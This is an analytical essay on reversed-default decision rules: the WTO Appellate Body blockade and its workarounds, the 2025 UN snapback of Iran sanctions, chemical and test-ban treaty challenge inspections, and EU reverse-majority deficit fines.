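The negotiators of the 1990s protected panels from blocking much better than they protected the Appellate Body. The Director-General can appoint panelists if the parties can't agree on them, but nobody can step in if the DSB fails to fill a vacancy on the Appellate Body.

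### Emptying the court

The Appellate Body has seven members, who serve four-year terms, renewable once, and three hear each appeal. In 2016 the Obama administration blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member who had sat on several cases the United States lost. Starshinova (2023), in *Is the MPIA a Solution to the WTO Appellate Body Crisis*, stresses that this happened before Donald Trump took office and that Democrats have historically held many of the American complaints more strongly than Republicans have.

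From 2017, the Trump administration blocked every appointment to the WTO's Appellate Body, and the seats emptied as members' terms ended. Two of the last three members finished their terms on 10 December 2019, which left too few to hear a new appeal. The last member's term ended in November 2020. The Biden administration continued to block appointments, and the second Trump administration has done the same.

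Other governments keep asking the DSB to start filling the Appellate Body's seats. On 24 November 2026 Colombia made the proposal for the 102nd time, on behalf of 132 of the WTO's 166 members, and the WTO reported that the United States again refused. American diplomats had argued in May that repeating a proposal that contains no reform achieves nothing, according to *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks* (Kanth, 2026).

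### Who appeals into the void

*Appeals after the Appellate Body* (Pahis 2024) provides the best count, covering the 25 reports that panels issued from 2020 through 2022. Governments appealed 18 of them (72%) into the void. The United States filed eight of these appeals, India three, and the EU, China, Pakistan, Morocco, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Indonesia one each.

Respondents filed 17 of the 18 appeals. A respondent that a panel has found in breach can escape the finding by appealing, because nobody will hear the appeal, but a complainant that loses gains nothing by doing so.

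Losing governments had appealed about 90% of panel reports in the years before the crisis, so the overall appeal rate of 80% in 2020–2022, including two appeals to arbitrators, was not unusual. But most appeals now ended the case. Lester compares the result to the later GATT years, though the share of reports left unadopted was somewhat higher in 2020–2022 than the 59% under GATT from 1990 to 1995. Both samples are small.

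Later totals are less reliable. The Wikipedia article *Appellate Body* says that, according to the WTO, 32 panel rulings had been appealed into the void by April 2025. That count may include appeals that the Appellate Body received before December 2019 and never finished. The EU filed another appeal into the void in November 2025 and the United States filed one in February 2026, so the total is at least 34.

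These figures leave out cases in which the threat of an appeal was enough to delay adoption. In April 2023 a panel ruled for Chinese Taipei (Taiwan's name in the WTO) against India's tariffs on electronics. The two sides have repeatedly asked the DSB to postpone adopting the ruling, and Third World Network, which follows the WTO for developing countries, reported a ninth delay, until 27 October 2026. India had already appealed into the void against a similar ruling won by Japan, and would probably have done the same here if Chinese Taipei had pressed for adoption.

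The void may also have discouraged complaints. Pahis counted 22 requests for consultations in the three years from 2020, or about seven a year, down from an average of 24 a year before. The pandemic may explain some of the fall. Yet 14 of the 22 disputes involved at least one government that had not promised to arbitrate appeals, so many complainants sued despite the risk. They may have hoped that a panel report would strengthen their position in negotiations even if the DSB never adopted it.

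### The American tax credits

In a recent case, DS623, China challenged clean-energy tax credits under the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 American law. Projects could earn a bonus credit by using enough American-made materials. On 30 January 2026, a panel found that the bonuses broke the GATT and the WTO's agreements on subsidies and on investment measures (Naidu, 2026, *Into the Void*).

The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which could not hear the case because the United States was blocking appointments to it. At the DSB meeting on 24 February, Kanth reported, the United States also blocked the proposal to fill the body's seats for the 95th time. China said it was disappointed. The United States replied that the panel had missed a chance to address China's policies for dominating industries such as renewable energy. That may be a fair complaint about China, but it does not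 rebut the panel's finding.

The EU's position was more awkward. In *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (2026), published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, the EU accepted that appeal was a right but said that using it amounted to "effectively blocking this dispute". At the same meeting, it defended its own 21 November 2025 appeal into the void, against a ruling on its duties on Indonesian stainless steel. The EU said that it had repeatedly offered Indonesia arbitration instead of an appeal, and that Indonesia had refused and had itself appealed an earlier ruling, on raw materials, into the void. In its notice of appeal, Indonesia complained that the EU had made no such offer.

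It is more defensible to refuse to be bound by an opponent who will not be bound in return than to close the court, but either way the winner is left with an unadopted report. Relations between the two improved, and by June they had agreed on a procedure for a palm oil dispute that could include arbitration of an appeal.

### Did the Appellate Body make new law?

Under Article 3.2 of the DSU, rulings may not "add to or diminish" members' rights and obligations. The United States argues that the Appellate Body did so for years. The core US complaint, set out in *U.S. Statements at the July 25, 2025, DSB Meeting* (Office of the US Trade Representative, 2025), is that the system adopted interpretations that departed from the agreed text and then treated them as precedent. The United States says it has identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. It also accuses the Appellate Body of missing its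 90-day deadline, re-examining facts that were for panels to decide, and giving opinions on questions it did not need to settle.

The most bitter argument was over "zeroing", a way of calculating anti-dumping duties. A company dumps when it exports a product for less than its normal value, usually the price at home. Suppose the home price is $100 and the company exports one unit at $80 and another at $120. On average it is not dumping. An authority that uses zeroing counts $20 of dumping on the $80 unit but counts zero, instead of minus $20, on the $120 unit, so it finds $20 of dumping on $200 of exports, a margin of 10%.

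The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against zeroing. American officials pointed out that the WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement does not mention the practice and requires panels to accept any permissible reading by a national authority. Their opponents relied on the same agreement's requirement of a "fair comparison" of prices. Both readings are arguable. When that happens, a court has to choose between them to decide the case, and the losing side can always call the choice new law.

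How often a country is sued also affects its view of the court. *Litigating Rivalry* (Comerma, 2026) counts 327 disputes against the United States, the EU, China and Russia from 1995 to September 2025, and the United States was the respondent in 165 of them. It therefore had more occasions than any other WTO member to form legal objections, though this does not show that those objections are wrong.

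### The check that members lost

A stronger version of the American case concerns the design of the system. Lamp (2025), in *Arrested norm development*, traces it to a 1988 remark by the European Community. The Community admitted that a veto over panel reports made a government "both judge and jury in its own case". But the veto also protected governments from being bound by a reading of the treaty that they had never accepted, and that protection was worth keeping.

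When negative consensus took away the veto, members collectively kept the exclusive authority to adopt binding interpretations of WTO agreements, which they could use to correct the judges. Lamp shows why this power is much weaker than the veto. A government used to be able to reject a panel's reasoning simply by objecting. Now it has to start a separate procedure, propose its own interpretation, and win the support of three-quarters of the members, which in practice means all of them. The members have not adopted any such interpretation in thirty years.

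The United States helped make the provisions on interpretation unusable, though it later had more reason than any other government to want them. An early draft from 1991 would have let members adopt interpretations by majority vote. Andrew Stoler, one of the American negotiators, recalled that his government feared developing countries would use such votes to undo what it had won, and that it had the provisions drafted "to ensure they would not be usable".

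Lamp concludes that the members' "underreach" contributed as much to the crisis as the judges' overreach. If the members had clarified the rules on zeroing after the first case, they could have avoided decades of litigation. This explains persuasively how the pressure built up, but it is less persuasive about the remedy, because the United States was largely alone in defending zeroing. A working procedure for correcting the judges might well have confirmed their ruling.

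Opponents of the blockade also make a narrower legal reply, that members have a duty to fill vacancies even while they discuss reform. Colombia repeats this each month. In late 2019, members considered a draft decision, prepared by New Zealand's ambassador David Walker, that restated the 90-day deadline, the limits on reviewing facts and the ban on adding obligations. The United States rejected it, arguing that new wording would not help until members understood why the Appellate Body had ignored the existing rules.

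IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* found that panels still treated Appellate Body decisions as implicitly authoritative after the court closed. If precedent was the problem, the blockade has stopped the Appellate Body from adding new precedents, but also from correcting the existing ones.

### A limited power to reject rulings

Some Americans saw this danger early and proposed restoring part of the veto. In his 2001 book *Free Trade, Sovereignty, Democracy*, Claude Barfield, a trade scholar in Washington, suggested letting a minority of governments set aside a ruling if they made up at least a third of the members and accounted for at least a quarter of trade among them. With today's membership, that would take at least 56 governments. Rulings would still stand by default, but blocking one would no longer require unanimity.

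The United States and Chile made a more modest proposal in December 2002. It would have allowed the parties to a dispute to agree to delete findings from a report, and allowed the DSB to adopt only part of a report. The parties could also have commented on a draft of each Appellate Body decision. The members never adopted the proposal.

Barfield's threshold would have kept the main benefit of negative consensus, since no government could reach it alone and few could assemble 55 allies. It might also have encouraged judges to be careful with rulings that alarmed many members. But large economies could have won those allies through aid, trade deals or threats more easily than small ones, and the adoption of each important ruling would have become a campaign for support. The joint American and Chilean plan avoided that problem, but it required the winner's consent to delete a finding, and a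 government that had just won a case on zeroing had no reason to agree.

A still milder proposal appears in a 2024 draft text of more than 50 pages, which came out of informal talks led by Marco Molina, a Guatemalan diplomat. It would let a working group of members recommend that the DSB declare an interpretation not "persuasive" for later cases. This would leave the result of the dispute alone and address only its value as precedent, which is what the United States says it minds most. But the declaration would probably need consensus, so the government that had won the argument could block it.

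### Tariffs and national security

None of these ideas would settle the disputes in which the United States denies that a panel may judge at all. In March 2018 it put tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, saying that imports threatened its national security. When several governments complained, the United States relied on Article XXI of the GATT, which allows a member to take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. The article lists the circumstances in which a member may do so, including "war or other emergency in international relations".

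The United States reads the words "which it considers" as covering the whole clause. On this reading, a government decides for itself whether its security is at stake and whether there is an emergency, and a panel can only note that the government has invoked the exception. The opposing view is that the government judges what is necessary, but a panel may check whether the emergency exists. A panel adopted the second reading in 2019, in a case Ukraine brought over Russian restrictions on goods in transit. It found that an emergency existed and that Russia had met the exception's conditions. Neither side appealed, and the DSB adopted the report.

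On 9 December 2022 panels applied the same approach to the metal tariffs in separate cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye. They found that the tariffs broke GATT rules and that the conditions the United States cited in world steel and aluminium markets were not an emergency in international relations. The United States rejected the rulings and said it would not remove the tariffs in response. In January 2023 it appealed all four to the Appellate Body, which had no members to hear them. The DSB has adopted none of the reports. In June 2025 the Trump administration raised the tariffs on both metals to 50% for most countries.

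Other complainants negotiated directly with the United States. Canada and Mexico settled in 2019 and India in 2023, each as part of a wider arrangement, so the four governments that insisted on a ruling have gained less than those that bargained.

The American position has some merit. Few governments would let three trade specialists decide whether they faced a military threat, and they might ignore a panel that tried. But if a government's word is enough, governments can justify any tariff as a security measure, and the rules no longer constrain them. Naidu warns that a fully self-judging exception would give rich states' industrial policy an immunity that most developing countries could not use. The United States has proposed that members adopt its reading as a formal interpretation, a procedure it had earlier helped to make unusable.

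European governments also invoke security. In July 2026 Russia asked for a panel on the EU's carbon border charge, which taxes the emissions embodied in some imports. The EU refused even to hold consultations. It explained in EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026) that it had in effect suspended its WTO obligations to Russia over the war in Ukraine, to protect its essential security interests. A war in Europe fits the words of Article XXI far better than a glut of steel does. Still, the EU used its one permitted objection against the panel, arguing that Russia could not expect to rely on WTO rules for better access to the EU market while waging the war.

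### An appeal court for volunteers

The most successful repair so far bypasses the United States. Article 25 of the DSU lets two governments settle a dispute by arbitration if both agree. In April 2020 a group of WTO members, including the EU and China, used it to create the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), under which each promises in advance to arbitrate appeals in any dispute with another participant.

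Before a panel circulates its final report, the parties can have it suspend its work, and either can then appeal to three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten. The arbitrators' award binds the parties without adoption by the DSB. If neither party appeals, the panel finishes and the DSB adopts its report as usual, because the parties have also promised not to use the ordinary appeal. A government therefore commits itself before it knows whether it will win or lose. Pahis points out that it would have little reason to agree after a loss.

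The arrangement addresses several American complaints. Arbitrators should issue an award within 90 days and decide only what the dispute requires. Colombia lost the first case, over its anti-dumping duties on frozen fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. The arbitrators took less than 90 days and gave more weight than the Appellate Body had to the clause requiring panels to accept permissible readings by national authorities. Türkiye, which is outside the arrangement, agreed to a similar procedure for a dispute with the EU over medicines.

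The law firm Aceris Law describes the second award under the arrangement itself, which concerned China's enforcement of intellectual property rights. The EU had complained about Chinese court orders that stopped patent owners from suing in other countries. The EU lost most of the case before the panel, appealed, and won on important points in July 2025. This is the best evidence that a great power will let outsiders rule against it when it has agreed to the procedure beforehand.

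By April 2026 the MPIA covered 61 WTO members and 60% of world trade, according to EEAS's *EU Statements as Delivered at the Regular DSB Meeting of 21 April* (2026). Barbados, Liechtenstein and Moldova had joined within weeks of one another (Global Affairs Canada 2026). But Grespan, an EU official, lists only three arbitrated appeals, two under the MPIA and the Turkish one, and the EU was a main party in all three. The low number is partly a good sign, because MPIA members have also settled several disputes or accepted panel reports without appealing. In Pahis's sample, respondents whose appeals had to go to arbitration appealed in only two of five disputes, while governments that could appeal into the void did so in 18 of 22.

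An award does not guarantee compliance either. In February 2026, more than three years after the frozen fries award, the EU still described the matter as unresolved, though it welcomed Colombia's efforts.

Gao's *Beyond the MPIA* is much more critical of the arrangement. Gao argues that its awards bind only the parties, that it may take away a right of appeal guaranteed by the DSU, and that members may grow comfortable with it and stop trying to restore the Appellate Body. The EU also changed its law so that it can retaliate against a government that appeals to the defunct Appellate Body and refuses arbitration. Gao considers this the unilateral punishment that the DSU forbids.

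Another of Gao's objections seems weaker. Gao says the side that appeals always wins, because only it may withdraw and it can do so when it expects to lose. But that side normally appealed because the panel had ruled against it, and withdrawing leaves the panel's ruling in place.

The arrangement prevents appeals into the void only between governments that have agreed to give them up. The United States has not joined and has called it an "ersatz Appellate Body", and Indonesia had turned down the EU's invitations as of February 2026. MPIA members can still appeal into the void against outsiders, as the EU, China and Pakistan did in Pahis's sample.

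### Voting the judges in

Gao proposes instead that WTO members appoint the Appellate Body by majority vote. The DSB must act by consensus, but the same governments also meet as the WTO's General Council, which may vote when consensus fails. Gao argues that the Council can fill the seats because it can decide any matter under the trade agreements.

Critics answer that the Council must respect the decision rules of the agreement concerned, and that the DSU assigns appointments to the DSB, which must make them by consensus. Gao replies that the consensus rule binds only the DSB, and that the WTO's founding agreement prevails over the DSU if they conflict. This reply is reasonable but not decisive, because governments that deliberately assigned appointments to a body that works by consensus probably did not mean another body to make them by vote.

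A vote to begin appointments would almost certainly pass, since 132 members sponsor the proposal. They have never called one, which Gao attributes to a "voting phobia". When Egypt suggested a vote in the GATT in 1992, Mexico compared voting to an atomic weapon, something to store but not to use. Gao thinks the United States has already used such a weapon by blocking appointments.

The fear has some basis, because many of the 132 rely on consensus to protect themselves on other questions. The United States would also not have consented to a court restored by vote, so it could call the judges' appointments illegal, ignore their rulings and perhaps leave the WTO. But in disputes among all other members, a vote would immediately end appeals into the void, which no other proposal can do without every government's agreement.

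### Making panel reports final

Members could also abolish the appeal. If panel reports were final, the DSB would adopt them by negative consensus, and the losing party could not block them by appealing. Two governments can already agree to this between themselves. In 2019 Indonesia and Vietnam agreed not to appeal any compliance panel report in a steel dispute if the Appellate Body could not hear the case.

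Making panel rulings final, with no appeal, is the repair closest to what the United States wants. In 2020 Robert Lighthizer, then the US Trade Representative, called for a single stage in which temporary panels would decide disputes quickly and bind only the parties. But many governments gave up their veto in the 1990s because they could appeal a bad ruling. The EU still insists on a right to appeal, and said the tax credit case showed the need for an appeal stage to correct panels' legal errors. Final rulings would also not persuade the United States that a panel may review its security claims.

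Compromises are possible. According to Third World Network, the DSB's chair asked members in June 2026 about limiting appeals to errors with a "material impact on implementation", presumably those that would change what the loser has to do. The chair also asked about giving panels more chance to fix mistakes before issuing a final report, which would restore some of the protection of an appeal without a separate court.

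The talks have made little progress. Members missed their 2024 deadline for a working system, and by September 2026 Trade β Blog's *WTO reform talks from 2022* (2026) reported no movement on dispute settlement since December 2024. The new chair, Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota of Brazil, has restarted discussions. A session on 27 October covered final panel reports and other ways of resolving disputes, and another on 24 November covered poorer members' access to the system. In July the EU had accepted such sessions only if they remained "purely informational", because it thought the conditions for negotiating were not yet right. The WTO's main reform programme also omits dispute settlement from its four tracks, which WTO (2026) lists as decision-making, foundational issues, development and a level playing field.

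Amending the DSU requires consensus, so the United States can block an amendment that restores the Appellate Body as it was, and the EU can block one that abolishes appeals.

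## How have reversed defaults worked in arms control and EU fiscal policy?

Governments have also adopted reversed defaults outside trade, in milder forms than the WTO's negative consensus. One brought back UN sanctions on Iran in 2025, another allows short-notice inspections under the chemical weapons treaty, and a third was supposed to make euro-area fines for excessive deficits nearly automatic.

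| Rule | What happens by default | What it takes to stop it | Who can start it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN resolution 2231 on Iran | Sanctions return after 30 days | Nine of the Security Council's 15 members vote to keep sanctions lifted, and no permanent member vetoes | Any participant in the 2015 nuclear deal |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Inspectors go to the site | Three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote against within 12 hours | Any member |
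| EU deficit rules of 2011 | The government pays a fine | A qualified majority of the other euro-area governments rejects it within ten days | The European Commission |

An accused state will usually lose the vote under rules like these. It might therefore try to influence whoever decides whether to start the process or writes the proposal, since a measure cannot take effect unless someone proposes it. The three cases support this hypothesis to different degrees.

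### A veto that could only bring sanctions back

In the nuclear deal of July 2015, known as the JCPOA, Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from UN sanctions. If Iran broke the deal, restoring the sanctions would ordinarily take a new Security Council resolution, which Russia or China could veto.

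Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, avoided this by changing the question put to the vote. Security Council Report, a research group that follows the Council, sets out the steps in *Iran* (2025). A participant that believes another is in "significant non-performance" can take the matter to the deal's Joint Commission, which has up to 35 days to resolve it. If that fails, the participant can notify the Security Council, which then has 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If no member has proposed one within ten days, the Council's president must propose one and put it to a vote. Unless the Council adopts a resolution in time, the old sanctions "snap back" into force.

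Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran, because Iran needed the resolution to pass. They could only vote for it and seek seven more votes to reach the required nine, and Britain, France or the United States could still veto it. Any of those three could therefore start the process and ensure that it succeeded, as long as it was still a participant in the deal.

Under this procedure, the Council also never votes on whether a state has broken its commitments. The British ambassador argued in 2025 that the procedure required only a notification of an issue that a participant "believes constitutes significant non-performance", as the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) did make a formal finding in June 2025, that Iran was violating its separate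 obligations to nuclear inspectors. The board decides by vote, so Iran's supporters could not block the finding alone.

Only participants in the deal could trigger the snapback. The United States left the deal in 2018, and when it tried to trigger the snapback in August 2020, most of the Council dismissed the attempt on the grounds that it was no longer a participant. The US government announced that the sanctions had returned, but almost every other government ignored this.

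### Thirty days in 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom, known as the E3, began the dispute procedure in January 2020 and then suspended it. By 2025 they had little time left, because the Council was due to end its consideration of Iran's nuclear programme on 18 October and Russia would take over the Council's presidency on 1 October.

The E3 notified the Council on 28 August. They cited a stockpile of more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit. It included several hundred kilograms enriched to 60%, not far below weapons grade, that inspectors could no longer account for. The E3 had offered to extend the resolution temporarily if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for this material and resumed talks with the United States. They said Iran had not taken up the offer.

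South Korea, which held the Security Council presidency that month, circulated the required draft on 8 September but delayed the vote while negotiations continued. The next day, in Cairo, Iran and the IAEA agreed on how to resume inspections. The agreement set no deadlines, and nobody could have checked Iran's compliance before the 30 days ran out, so the deal apparently did little to reassure the E3.

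On 19 September, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in the Council to continue sanctions relief, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. The draft was five votes short of passing, so no permanent member needed to veto it. On 26 September the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the resolution until 18 April 2026, again by four votes to nine with two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September in New York, when it was already 28 September in Europe.

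### Did the snapback happen?

After the second vote, the Russian representative said, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback". China, Iran and Russia had already called the E3's notification "null and void". The Secretary-General's report, the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025), summarises the letters from both sides. The three states argued that the E3 could not enforce the deal because they had broken their own commitments under it. Iran and Russia also argued that the E3 had never properly completed the dispute procedure they began in 2020. After 18 October, all three states added that resolution 2231 had expired, along with all its provisions.

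The E3 replied that the deal's coordinator had confirmed the start of the dispute procedure in January 2020, and that they had followed the resolution "to the letter". They have the better argument on the text, which requires a notification from a participant but does not require that participant to have complied with the deal itself. The expiry argument depends on the other arguments, because if the old sanctions resolutions had validly returned in September, the end of resolution 2231 three weeks later would not remove them.

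The complaint about fairness is stronger. The United States had left the deal and imposed its own sanctions before Iran began exceeding the limits, and Iran says the Europeans then failed to deliver the promised economic benefits. A neutral tribunal might have found this relevant, but resolution 2231 did not provide for one. The UN Secretariat notified governments on 28 September that the old resolutions applied again, and Iran objected to that too.

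By late 2026, governments were applying or ignoring the sanctions depending on which side they took in this argument. The EU had restored its own corresponding measures within days of the snapback. In January 2026 the United States and 40 other countries met in Prague to discuss carrying out the restored resolutions, according to Iran Watch's *Implementation of Iran-Related United Nations Security Council Resolutions* (2026). *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026) reported on 1 October that the British ambassador had told the General Assembly that the sanctions "remain fully in force" and bind every member state, while Russia and China say there are no UN sanctions to apply.

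### Sanctions without monitors

It is hard to establish how well individual countries comply, because the panel of experts meant to report violations never started work. The snapback revived the panel, along with a committee of Council members to supervise the sanctions, but appointing the experts required consensus (Nichols 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). The Secretary-General proposed names, but Council members never approved them.

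They could not agree on a chair for the committee either. By August 2026 this dispute had held up the choice of chairs for the Council's other committees for eight months, a delay that elected and incoming members called the longest in the Council's history (Massoud (2026), in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*). In March, when the United States held the presidency, it tried to get round the problem by acting as committee chair and drafting the overdue report, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Russia and China opposed the report.

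On 17 September 2026 the panel's mandate came up for renewal by an ordinary resolution, which a permanent member could veto. Eleven members voted in favour and two abstained, but Russia and China vetoed it. The committee still exists because, unlike the panel, it has no fixed term, according to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026) mentions one possible substitute, a monitoring team run by Western governments, like the one set up after Russia ended the UN's monitoring of North Korea in 2024.

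Resolution 2231 thus had much the same flaw as the WTO's rules for the Appellate Body. It protected the central decision from a veto but left the appointments that supported that decision open to one. If the resolution had let the Secretary-General name the experts and had given the panel no end date, Russia and China would have had far fewer ways to obstruct it.

The sanctions also have not got inspectors back to Iran's key sites. A year later, the IAEA still could not verify the size or location of the uranium stockpile. The snapback can't fairly be judged on this alone, because Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and a longer war began in 2026. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance (Massoud (2026), in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). Russia and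 China were denying that the Council had any further role in the matter.

### Inspections with 12 hours' notice

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies a reversed default to fact-finding. Inspectors from the OPCW, the body that implements the convention, routinely visit sites that governments have declared. A member that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection of any place on that member's territory, declared or not.

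*Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* sets out the procedure. The requesting state sends its request to the Executive Council and the Director-General, who must warn the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive. The Council also has 12 hours to cancel the inspection, but only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote, so if both sit on the Council, nine of the other 39 members can prevent cancellation by not voting.

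The accused state must let the inspectors in, but it may protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. Under the convention's rules, it can wait up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country before giving access to the site. The inspection then lasts at most 84 hours, unless the accused state agrees to more.

After the inspection, the team reports to all members, and the Council considers whether a violation has occurred. The default is no longer reversed at this stage, because a decision on substance needs two-thirds of the Council, or 28 votes. An accused state with 14 supporters or abstainers on the Council could therefore prevent a finding based on what the inspectors saw, even though it could not keep them out.

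### Why nobody has requested one

No member has ever used this power. Governments rarely explain publicly why they did not accuse another state, so their reasons have to be inferred mostly from the rules and from what they did instead.

The requesting state takes most of the risk, although every member benefits if the inspection succeeds. It must supply the information behind its suspicion, which may expose an informant or a method of surveillance. The accused state has several days to move or clean equipment, and if the inspectors then find nothing, it can present their report as an acquittal. The Council must also consider whether the requester abused its right to request an inspection, and may make it pay some of the costs. The accused state can retaliate with its own request, which worries countries with large chemical industries or defence laboratories.

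Governments also had less confrontational options. After the poisoning of the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny in 2020, 45 members used another part of Article IX to put written questions to Russia, which had ten days to answer. Russia responded with questions of its own. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, Britain invited OPCW experts to take samples on British soil, which did not require Russia's permission. The OPCW also sent fact-finding missions to Syria with the government's agreement. In 2018, OPCW members voted to let the organisation name those responsible for attacks.

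The power to demand an inspection may also have deterred some cheating without being used. It did not deter all cheating, since OPCW investigators concluded that Syria's air force had used chemical weapons after Syria joined the convention.

The implied accusation probably deters governments from requesting challenge inspections more than the voting rule does. Under the Vienna Document, a military transparency agreement among OSCE members, a state can demand to inspect an area of another's territory, and the other can hardly refuse until it has accepted three such visits in a year. Governments made these requests routinely before the invasion of Ukraine. Such a request implies no wrongdoing, whereas requesting a challenge inspection, which no government has ever done, would look like a very serious charge.

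### The test ban's higher hurdle

The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 requires political approval before inspectors can go. At least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council must vote for an inspection within 96 hours of the request, according to the text in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996). As in the chemical treaty, the two states involved may speak but not vote. If both are on the Council, 20 other members can prevent an inspection by abstaining or staying away.

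Once the inspectors have started, the default reverses. They send a progress report within 25 days, and the inspection continues unless a majority of all members votes within 72 hours to stop it. Drilling, which may be the only way to prove that an underground explosion was nuclear, requires another majority vote in favour. The accused state's allies thus have their best chance to block the inspection at the beginning, when the requester has only seismic data and intelligence as evidence.

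China pressed for the 30-vote requirement late in the negotiations because it distrusted inspection requests based on other countries' intelligence. The concern was reasonable, since a request might be a pretext for looking around a military site. The treaty text published by its organisation, the CTBTO, also sets penalties for abusing the right to request an inspection, which include losing that right for a time and losing a seat on the Council.

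The treaty has never entered into force, because several of the 44 countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. No state has therefore been able to request an inspection, and it is impossible to say whether the higher hurdle would discourage requests. No state has requested an inspection under the chemical treaty either, although its hurdle is lower. A higher hurdle might conceivably lead to more requests, because a state that needs the support of 30 governments would share the blame for a mistaken accusation instead of taking it alone, as it would if it could send inspectors by itself.

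### How the EU made fines harder to stop

EU governments are supposed to keep their budget deficits below 3% of GDP. Under the original rules, the Commission, the EU's executive, could recommend action against a government that failed to correct an excessive deficit, but a qualified majority of finance ministers had to approve it. In November 2003 the ministers refused to act against France and Germany and suspended the procedure. Several of the governments voting had deficit problems themselves or expected to.

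After the euro crisis began, the EU reversed the vote on penalties for countries using the euro. Under a 2011 regulation, the ministers first decide whether a government has failed to take effective action. If they decide it has, the Commission has 20 days to recommend a fine, normally 0.2% of GDP. The fine takes effect unless a qualified majority of the other euro-area governments rejects it within ten days, a procedure called reverse qualified majority voting. A qualified majority is at least 55% of those governments, representing at least 65% of their combined population.

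The preceding finding still needed an ordinary qualified majority. In the Fiscal Compact, a separate treaty signed in 2012, euro-area governments promised to support the Commission at that stage too, unless a qualified majority of them opposed it. This nearly reversed the default for the finding as well, though only through a promise about how governments would vote.

Van Aken and Artige (2013), in *Reverse Majority Voting in Comparative Perspective*, compare this rule with WTO dispute settlement and the EU's procedure for anti-dumping duties. All three make a proposal hard to vote down, but their differences matter at least as much, particularly in who makes the proposal and why.

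At the WTO, the government that brings a case has lost trade. The three panelists who write the ruling do not have to work with the losing government on next year's budget. In an anti-dumping case, an industry that is losing sales usually complains, and the Commission investigates. Nobody has a comparable interest in fining Spain for its deficit. The Commission has to start the case, judge the facts and choose the penalty, even though it needs Spain's cooperation on almost everything else it does.

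A single government that supports a WTO report can secure its adoption, but a fine for a deficit needs enough governments not to vote against it. In practice this should be easy, because abstaining helps the Commission.

### The fines for Spain and Portugal

The first real test came in 2016. Spain's deficit for 2015 was about 5.1% of GDP against a target of 4.2%, and Portugal's was 4.4% when it should have fallen below 3%. The Commission put off its decision in May, with a Spanish election due on 26 June, and made it on 7 July. On 12 July the finance ministers agreed that neither government had taken effective action.

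Under the standard formula, Spain now faced a fine of just over €2 billion and Portugal one of about €360 million. But the regulation let the Commission reduce or cancel a fine because of exceptional economic circumstances or after a reasoned request from the government concerned. Both governments sent requests, citing their reforms and the difficult economic conditions. On 27 July the Commission recommended fines of zero. The ministers accepted this in August and gave both countries new deadlines.

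The reversed vote now made the Commission's lenience hard to overturn. Ministers who thought Spain should pay would have needed a qualified majority to change the recommendation, the same majority that opponents of a large fine would have needed to block it. Jeroen Dijsselbloem, the Dutch finance minister who chaired meetings of his euro-area colleagues, said he was disappointed, but the fines stayed at zero.

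In 2003 the decisive bargaining took place among the ministers, over how they would vote. By the time of Spain's case, the lobbying had moved to the Commission. Wolfgang Schäuble, Germany's finance minister and for years one of the strictest defenders of the deficit rules, reportedly telephoned commissioners to argue against punishing Spain.

Most ministers probably did not want to fine Spain and Portugal, and under the old rule they could have declined to approve a penalty, so the two countries might have escaped fines under that rule too. Restraint also made economic sense, because a fine makes a deficit larger. Portugal brought its deficit well below 3% that year without paying one. But the new rule was meant to make penalties credible, and when the EU revised its fiscal rules in 2024, it had still never fined a government for its deficit.

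In July 2015 EU ministers fined Spain almost €19 million under the same 2011 regulation for a different offence, after the regional authorities in Valencia misreported their deficit figures. The fine needed an ordinary qualified majority in favour. It passed, presumably because it was small, the misconduct was clear and few other governments feared a similar charge.

### Where the pressure went

The EU case supports the hypothesis best because the same institutions dealt with the same kind of offence under both rules. Governments lobbied ministers when ministers had to approve a penalty, then switched to lobbying the Commission once ministers could only block one.

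The evidence from Iran is more mixed. In the summer of 2025 Iran and its supporters did concentrate their pressure on the E3. Iran questioned their right to act at all and warned that it might leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty if they went ahead. But the E3 also had bargaining power, because nobody else could stop the sanctions from returning, so Iran had to negotiate with them over inspectors and uranium. After the sanctions returned, Russia and China shifted their efforts from the E3 to the committee and the panel.

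Challenge inspections fit the hypothesis only weakly. The burden falls on the requester, but no state has requested an inspection, so there is no record of an accused state trying to dissuade a requester. Fear of an embarrassing result could explain the lack of requests just as well as fear of the accused state.

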